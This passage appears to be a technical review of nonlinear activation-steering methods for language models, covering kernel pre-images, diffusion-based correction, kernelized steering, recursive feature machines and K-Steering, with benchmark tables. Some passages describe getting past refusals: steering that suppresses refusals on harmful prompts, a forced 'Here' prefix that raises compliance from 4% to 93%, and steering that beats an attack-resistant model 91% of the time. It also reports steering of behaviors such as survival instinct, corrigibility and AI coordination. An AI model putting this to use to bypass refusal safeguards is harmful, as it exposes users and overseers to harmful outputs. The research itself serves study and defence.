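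A simpler argument leads to nearly the same conclusion and also covers kernel methods. Suppose a method edits one layer. Linear steering can turn a given activation x into a given natural activation x′ at no more than one steering strength α. With a polynomial inverse map, each coordinate of the shift is a polynomial in α, so only finitely many strengths turn x into x′, unless the shift is zero for every α. There are countably many pairs of activations, so at all but countably many strengths, no edited activation equals a natural one.

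Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three models with up to about one billion parameters. They used ten harmful prompts with steering that suppresses refusals and ten other prompts with steering toward an "evil" persona. The SipIt algorithm, which tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, recovered the original prompts from natural activations but found no match for the steered ones, even at the first token. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

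SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tested longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of harmful answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B complied more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. These searches can't rule out every prompt. The theorem covers only exact matches and doesn't account for the rounding in heavily compressed models, although a 4-bit model gave similar results. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close a natural activation can come to a steered one.

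### Whether it matters

The theorem alone doesn't give us a reason to distrust an edit, because adding even a billionth of a unit in almost any direction also produces an activation that no prompt produces, and no one would expect that to harm the model. An activation that came from a prompt can also be unsuitable. For example, an inverse map with a very narrow kernel may return a copy of a training activation that belongs to a different token.

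Models can also behave similarly with different activations. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their answers to harmful requests with the word "Here". In Llama-3-8B, this raised the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% reached with steering. When they asked a model to copy a steered answer word for word, it did so with activations that differed from the steered ones.

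*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes harmless departures from the natural range. If later layers don't use a direction, moving the activation along it doesn't change the output. Other directions also seem to tolerate some movement. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes plateaus around real activations, within which small changes hardly affect the output. This is a good argument that exact reachability doesn't matter to someone who only wants a certain behavior and has tested it thoroughly.

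The best counterargument is that tests can't cover every context. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural class-A activations switch on one of the first two units, and no natural activation switches on the third. Adding the difference of the class means to the two class-B activations makes both scores positive, so the steering appears to work even though one of those scores comes entirely from the third unit.

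They then add a context value that pushes the prediction toward a third class, C. With their weights, the edited activation switches to C when this value exceeds 0.75, while natural activations switch only above 1.25. A test that keeps the value below 0.75 would not detect this difference.

The same example shows that staying inside the convex hull of natural activations is not enough. Grant and colleagues move the edited activation to the nearest point in the hull of class A. This switches off the third unit but also reduces the score to zero, so the network no longer predicts A. That nearest point is the midpoint of the two natural class-A activations, and a weighted-average inverse map returns averages of this kind.

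Experiments on trained models show that departures from natural activations can distort the output. *The Shape of Beliefs (2026)* studies activations from which a language model predicts numbers with a roughly normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700 produced the intended mean of 500 along the way, but the spread was much too large. Steering along the curve of natural activations preserved the spread. A test of the mean alone would have missed this difference. In small synthetic networks, Grant and colleagues found that interventions worked less well on new classes the further they moved activations from their natural distribution (R² = 0.73).

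For controlling behavior, the distance from natural activations matters more than whether an exact match exists, and a large distance is a reason to test more contexts. Reachability matters directly when someone uses steering to explain how a model normally works, or to argue that a prompt could cause the same failure. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist attacks on its internal activations. The "Here" attack never worked on it, but steering succeeded 91% of the time.

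### Moving activations back toward the normal range

The simplest correction is to rescale a steered activation to its original length, as *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* does. This changes little for moderate edits, since a perpendicular shift of length 4 increases an activation's length only from 20 to 20.4. With most kernels, rescaling also moves the activation's image in the feature space, so the comparison with the target has to come after rescaling.

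Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, correct the direction as well. They train a diffusion model on one billion activations, so that it learns to turn noise into realistic activations. To correct a steered activation, they mix it with an equal weight of noise, then use the model to remove the noise in small steps. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the original activation. On Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the correction made text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept, both for SAE directions and for three personality traits. It helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, so it may help less with small edits.

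Even without an edit, the correction raised the base model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. The diffusion model also processes each activation separately, without the surrounding text, so it can return an activation that is typical in general but wrong for that token. With 3.4 billion parameters and 19 denoising steps, it needs about eight times as much computation per token as the language model. Luo and colleagues applied the correction to linear steering, and its effect on the output of a kernel inverse is untested.

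They check the realism of their samples with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance from real activations was 5.9 for generated samples and 6.9 for SAE reconstructions, while two sets of real activations were 2.6 apart. The same measure can show whether a kernel inverse returns activations with an unusual mean or covariance, but it doesn't test whether each activation belongs to the right token. If all the natural activations in a text were shuffled among its tokens, the distance between the original and shuffled sets would be zero, even though the model could no longer process the text correctly.

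## Editing activations with a kernel but without an inverse

When an inverse map fails its tests, one can still use the kernel to score activations. The score is high for activations that resemble examples of the wanted behavior and low for those that resemble examples without it. The edit moves the activation in a direction that raises this score. Because the edit happens in activation space, it needs no inverse map.

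### Kernelized activation steering

Abdullaev and colleagues, who ran the October 2026 retest of Curveball, build their score by carrying the difference of means over into the feature space. Let the b⁽ʲ⁾ be activations that show the behavior (set B) and the a⁽ⁱ⁾ activations that don't (set A). The difference between the two mean images is

v_φ = (1/n_B) Σⱼ φ(b⁽ʲ⁾) − (1/n_A) Σᵢ φ(a⁽ⁱ⁾).

The score of an activation x is the inner product of its image with this vector, which needs only kernel values:

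Π(x) = ⟨φ(x), v_φ⟩ = (1/n_B) Σⱼ k(x, b⁽ʲ⁾) − (1/n_A) Σᵢ k(x, a⁽ⁱ⁾).

This is the average similarity to set B minus the average similarity to set A. For the Gaussian kernel, its gradient is

∇Π(x) = (1/σ²) [(1/n_B) Σⱼ k(x, b⁽ʲ⁾)(b⁽ʲ⁾ − x) − (1/n_A) Σᵢ k(x, a⁽ⁱ⁾)(a⁽ⁱ⁾ − x)].

Each example in B pulls x toward itself, and each example in A pushes it away. The method then takes a step of fixed length η along the gradient:

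x ← x + η ∇Π(x) / ‖∇Π(x)‖.

The method can repeat this step, and it can subtract a penalty (λ/2)‖x − x₀‖² from the score to keep the result near the original activation x₀. By default, it takes one step and sets λ to zero.

With the linear kernel x·y, the gradient is μ_B − μ_A everywhere, so the method becomes ordinary difference-of-means steering. With the quadratic kernel (x·y + c)², the gradient is Mx plus a multiple of μ_B − μ_A, where M is a fixed matrix proportional to the difference between the two sets' second-moment matrices.

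Statisticians use the same score to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. With a Gaussian kernel, it can detect differences between sets that have the same mean. Suppose each activation is a single number, set A is at 0, and set B has one example at −3 and one at 3. Both sets have mean 0, so linear steering does nothing. With σ = 1, the gradient of the Gaussian score at 0.5 has size 0.49 and points toward 3, and at −0.5 it points toward −3. But about nine tenths of that gradient comes from the term that pushes activations away from A. On a line, moving away from A leads to B, but in thousands of dimensions it may lead to a region with no examples.

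### What the step has to do with the pre-image

Suppose the edit's target is t = φ(x₀) + αv_φ. As in the fixed-point method, the best pre-image under a Gaussian kernel maximizes the target's inner product with φ(x), which is k(x, x₀) + αΠ(x). Kernelized activation steering keeps the score Π(x) but replaces k(x, x₀) with the distance penalty. Close to x₀, k(x, x₀) is about 1 − ‖x − x₀‖²/2σ², so the two problems nearly agree if λ = 1/(ασ²). Setting λ to zero corresponds to an infinitely strong edit, in which the original activation no longer matters.

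With a single step, the choice of λ makes no difference, because k(x, x₀) and the penalty both have zero gradient at x₀. The step is in the direction that reduces the feature-space error fastest. Mika's fixed-point iteration, started at x₀, takes its first step in the same direction as long as 1 + αΠ(x₀) is positive. But it computes the length of that step from α and the kernel values and then continues iterating, while Kernelized activation steering moves every activation by η in a single step.

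For example, let σ = 1, with one example of A at 0, one of B at 2, and x₀ = 0. If α is 1, the target is φ(2), and the exact pre-image is 2. Mika's iteration reaches it in the first step, but the fixed-length step does so only if η is 2.

| Step length η | Score after the step | Feature-space error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.86 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.41 |

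A step of 4 leaves the activation as far from the target as it was before the edit, and a step of 10 leaves it farther away. Both steps still raise the score, because any long move away from A does. A higher score is therefore poor evidence that the intended edit took place.

The method never chooses α, so it has no target to check against. One can still measure whether the image moved in the intended direction. If y is the edited activation, the cosine of the angle between φ(y) − φ(x₀) and v_φ is

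[Π(y) − Π(x₀)] / (‖v_φ‖ √(2 − 2k(y, x₀))).

In the example, it is 1 for a step of 2, 0.54 for a step of 4 and 0.46 for a step of 10. On real activations it may be well below 1 even for good steps, so it is more useful for comparing step lengths than as a fixed threshold.

### When the step is too long

Abdullaev and colleagues prove that a step raises the penalized score if η is less than ‖∇F(x)‖/(H + λ/2). Here F is the score minus the penalty, and H is an upper limit on how sharply the kernel curves. Their value of H for the Gaussian kernel depends on the size of the region containing the activations, but 1/σ² is always enough. With λ = 0, the condition then simplifies to

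η < σ²‖∇Π(x)‖.

The right side can't exceed about 1.2σ, so the guarantee never covers longer steps. In the example above, it covers steps only up to 0.27, although the best step is 2. Abdullaev and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can be conservative and choose η by testing instead.

Normalizing the gradient causes problems far from the data. If every example is about 6σ away, the guarantee covers only steps shorter than a ten-millionth of σ, but the method still takes a full step of length η. The nearest examples dominate the direction, and if they belong to A, the step leads farther from the data. In their multiple-choice experiments, Abdullaev and colleagues divide by 10⁻¹² whenever the gradient's norm is smaller than that, so the step shrinks toward zero at extreme distances but not at moderate ones. A simple safeguard is to skip the edit when the largest kernel value is close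 to zero.

### How nonlinear the direction is

By default, σ is the median distance between two examples. As with the fixed-point iteration, activations spread evenly over thousands of dimensions then have nearly equal kernel values (about 0.61), which makes the edit close to linear. To see how close, let c_A and c_B be the average kernel values of x with the two sets, and m_A and m_B the means of the sets weighted by those kernel values. The gradient is proportional to

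c_B(m_B − m_A) + (c_A − c_B)(x − m_A).

The first part is nearly the difference of means. The second part pushes x away from the mean of A, which exaggerates how this token differs from the average. If x resembles set A and the two means are 0.3σ apart, the second part is about a tenth as long as the first, and the step is only about 6 degrees from the linear direction.

With a σ one third as large, the second part is longer than the first, and the angle grows to about 50 degrees. These activations have no curved structure, so the edit can vary between tokens without reflecting any structure in the model, as with Curveball's inverse map. Testing the method on synthetic activations with the same means and covariances as the real ones would show how much of the variation arises this way.

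### Results on six behaviors

Abdullaev and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about six behaviors, with a system prompt that discouraged each behavior. They measured the probability of the answer letter that showed the behavior. For every method, they chose the layer and strength on 50 questions and tested on 50 others. For the kernel method, they also chose among five kernels and tuned the kernel's parameters. The clustering method, CHaRS, divides both sets of activations into clusters and steers between them. The entries are percentages.

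| Behavior | Gemma-2-9B: means | Clusters | Kernel | Mistral-7B: means | Clusters | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 81.42 | 83.26 | 81.73 | 53.86 | 59.34 | 70.80 |
| Corrigibility | 70.96 | 95.99 | 84.90 | 80.10 | 80.17 | 92.93 |
| Hallucination | 93.29 | 94.27 | 97.11 | 69.40 | 65.83 | 85.92 |
| Myopic reward | 91.05 | 91.03 | 91.03 | 43.83 | 44.08 | 83.86 |
| Survival instinct | 73.24 | 68.39 | 75.54 | 71.42 | 65.37 | 73.74 |
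| Sycophancy | 73.09 | 73.28 | 73.08 | 79.27 | 80.20 | 80.31 |
| Average | 80.51 | 84.37 | 83.90 | 66.31 | 65.83 | 81.26 |
| General ability | 58.99 | 59.71 | 56.54 | 58.77 | 58.18 | 62.28 |

The unsteered averages were 21.80% on Gemma and 31.69% on Mistral, so all three methods had large effects. They also greatly reduced general ability, an average over five standard tests, which was 71.67% on Gemma and 69.70% on Mistral before steering.

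On Mistral, the kernel method clearly beat the other two, with the strongest effect and the least damage. On Gemma, the result was closer to a trade-off than an improvement, because the kernel method beat the difference of means by 3.4 points but lost 2.5 more points of general ability, and over two thirds of its lead came from corrigibility.

Part of the lead may come from having more settings to choose from. With the Gaussian kernel alone, the averages were 82.46% on Gemma and 70.54% on Mistral, 2 and 4 points above the difference of means. Choosing among kernels on 50 questions was unreliable. For survival instinct on Gemma, the kernel chosen this way was Laplace, although the other four all scored about 82% on the test questions.

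Most of the gain on Mistral came with a kernel that compares only the directions of activations, which averaged 81.13% by itself. Its gradient is perpendicular to x, so a short step hardly changes the activation's length. This property might explain the gain even if curvature plays no part. One could test this by removing the component of the difference of means that is parallel to x and steering with the rest.

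These tests score a single answer letter, so they provide little evidence about long answers. In the retest on refusal, the Gaussian version was stronger than a linear method on two of three models and equal on the third. It was also fast, taking 11.61 seconds for fifty multiple-choice questions, compared with 11.48 for linear steering and 11.44 without steering.

### The Nyström version

Abdullaev and colleagues also replaced the kernel with a Nyström approximation built from 64 landmarks. All the examples still help to determine the landmarks' weights, but only the landmarks pull or push the activation. On Gemma, the probabilities were:

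| Behavior | Exact kernel | Nyström |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 40.19 | 42.18 |
| Corrigibility | 43.45 | 51.80 |
| Hallucination | 55.01 | 54.13 |
| Myopic reward | 58.48 | 55.26 |
| Survival instinct | 43.83 | 43.76 |
| Sycophancy | 53.69 | 53.23 |

The approximation helped with corrigibility and slightly with AI coordination, reduced the effects on hallucination and myopic reward, and made almost no difference to the other two behaviors. It weakened the effect on refusal in all three models, severely in two of them. Since each version used its own best layer and strength, the comparison doesn't isolate the approximation error. There is little reason to risk using the approximation, because the exact method adds only about 1.5% to the running time.

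The exact results here are far below those in the main comparison because this test searched only two layers and used the default bandwidth. With the wider search, the Gaussian kernel scored 85.38% on corrigibility instead of 43.45%. That difference is larger than most differences between methods, so a comparison that tunes the layer for only one method can easily favor the wrong method.

### Fitting a kernel predictor and steering linearly

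Another approach uses the kernel only to find a direction. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues published it in *Science* in February 2026. It relies on recursive feature machines, which learn which directions in the input matter for a prediction:

1. Fit a kernel regression f that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present.
2. Compute the gradient of f at each training activation, and average the outer products: M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)∇f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)ᵀ.
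3. Change the kernel's distance to √((x − y)ᵀM(x − y)), so that directions in which f changes quickly count for more. Refit f, and repeat a few times.
4. Take the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, and add a multiple of it to the activations.

The predictor is nonlinear, but the edit is the same for every token, so it discards the structure that other kernel edits try to use. For example, if the concept is the squared radius and the activations are spread evenly around circles, the gradients point outward in every direction. M is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so no eigenvector has a larger eigenvalue than the others.

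For many concepts, one direction seems to be enough. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that researchers identified and steered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. Finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples.

The success rate depends heavily on details unrelated to the kernel. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B. With the original choice of token for collecting activations, steering worked for 49.3% of the 512 concepts. Choosing, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the words introducing the concept raised this to 78.2%. Replacing yes-or-no labels with ones that reflected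 the amount of attention raised it above 90%, and the full method reached about 95%. The better choice of token brought similar gains with linear regression and the difference of means. A failed steering attempt is therefore weak evidence that a concept is curved.

A linear direction can also adapt to the token. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction d but compute the strength from the activation:

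x ← x + (c·x + c₀)d.

They learn c and c₀ from ten examples of prompts with the desired answers. On 11 tasks, this method had a higher average score than a fixed strength for all four models and all three ways of finding d. Another adaptive method, which multiplied one fixed strength by a learned gate, did no better than the fixed strength alone. Still, some cases that seem to need curved steering may just need different strengths on different tokens.

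### Following the gradient of a classifier

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks et al., 2025) introduces K-Steering, which replaces the kernel score with a neural network. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and predicts which of several behaviors an activation shows. To steer, the method subtracts the network's average output for the unwanted behaviors from its average output for the wanted ones, then moves the activation along the gradient of that difference. It can repeat this with shrinking steps. A single network handles any combination of the behaviors it was trained on.

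Oozeer and colleagues tested steering on six conversational tones and ten debating styles, and measured the effect with another classifier on the model's final layer. When they steered OLMo-2-7B toward one tone, K-Steering raised that tone's probability by 0.37 on average, compared with 0.11 for the difference of means. But the measuring classifier had the same design as the one that guided the steering, so it may make the same mistakes. They also used a language model to judge the 15 cases in which the classifier's scores for the two methods differed most, and in five of them it chose a different winner from the classifier. When both methods edited every layer, neither was clearly better.

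On both models tested, K-Steering left accuracy on a small knowledge test unchanged to three decimal places. This could mean that the steering was harmless or that it hardly affected short answers. In free text, large steps quickly made the output incoherent. *ORBIT* (2026) objects that K-Steering requires training a classifier and is tied to a fixed set of behaviors.

Far from the data, a Gaussian score approaches zero, but a ReLU network's outputs can keep growing linearly. The network's gradient can therefore keep pushing the activation outward, toward regions where the classifier is confident without data to support it.

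### Inverting or not inverting

The methods differ in which part of the edit they adapt to the token.

| Method | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball steering | varies | varies |
| Kernelized activation steering | varies | fixed |
| Recursive feature machine | fixed | fixed |
| Contextual linear steering | fixed | varies |
| K-Steering | varies | varies |

The main advantage of working without an inverse is that it avoids reconstruction errors. A step of zero leaves the activation unchanged without needing a residual. Users of kernelized activation steering also set the length of the edit directly, in the units of the activations. Curveball's step lengths vary, which makes side effects harder to control, although Raval and colleagues count this variation as a strength. The gradient method may also need less data, since it had a strong effect in the retest with the same 256 examples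 as Curveball.

Without an inverse, one can't specify a target for the edit in kernel feature space. An inverse map can attempt an edit such as "set this kernel coordinate to 2 and leave the others alone", and one can measure how close the result came. A gradient step only moves the activation in a direction that increases a score. This limitation matters most for concept erasure, which has to remove the concept from every activation, whatever its original class. Moving all activations until they have the same score would make that score useless for detecting the concept, but other classifiers could still detect it. The limitation also matters for ordered concepts such as weekdays, where the aim may be to change Monday to Thursday specifically, rather than to any other day.

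Avoiding the inverse also does not keep activations in their normal range, since a gradient step of fixed length can move them outside it. The edited activations therefore need the same tests as activations produced by an inverse map.

Recursive feature machines have the strongest record across many concepts, and their directions add almost no computation when the model runs, so they are a sensible choice unless there is evidence that one direction is not enough. K-Steering is most useful for combining several behaviors, provided that the results are evaluated with something other than a similar classifier. Kernelized activation steering needs no training and is easy to compare with a linear baseline, because switching to the linear kernel changes only the direction of the step. If the Gaussian kernel does no better than the linear one at the same layer and step length, building an inverse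 for it is unlikely to be worth the effort, unless the edit has to reach a specific destination.
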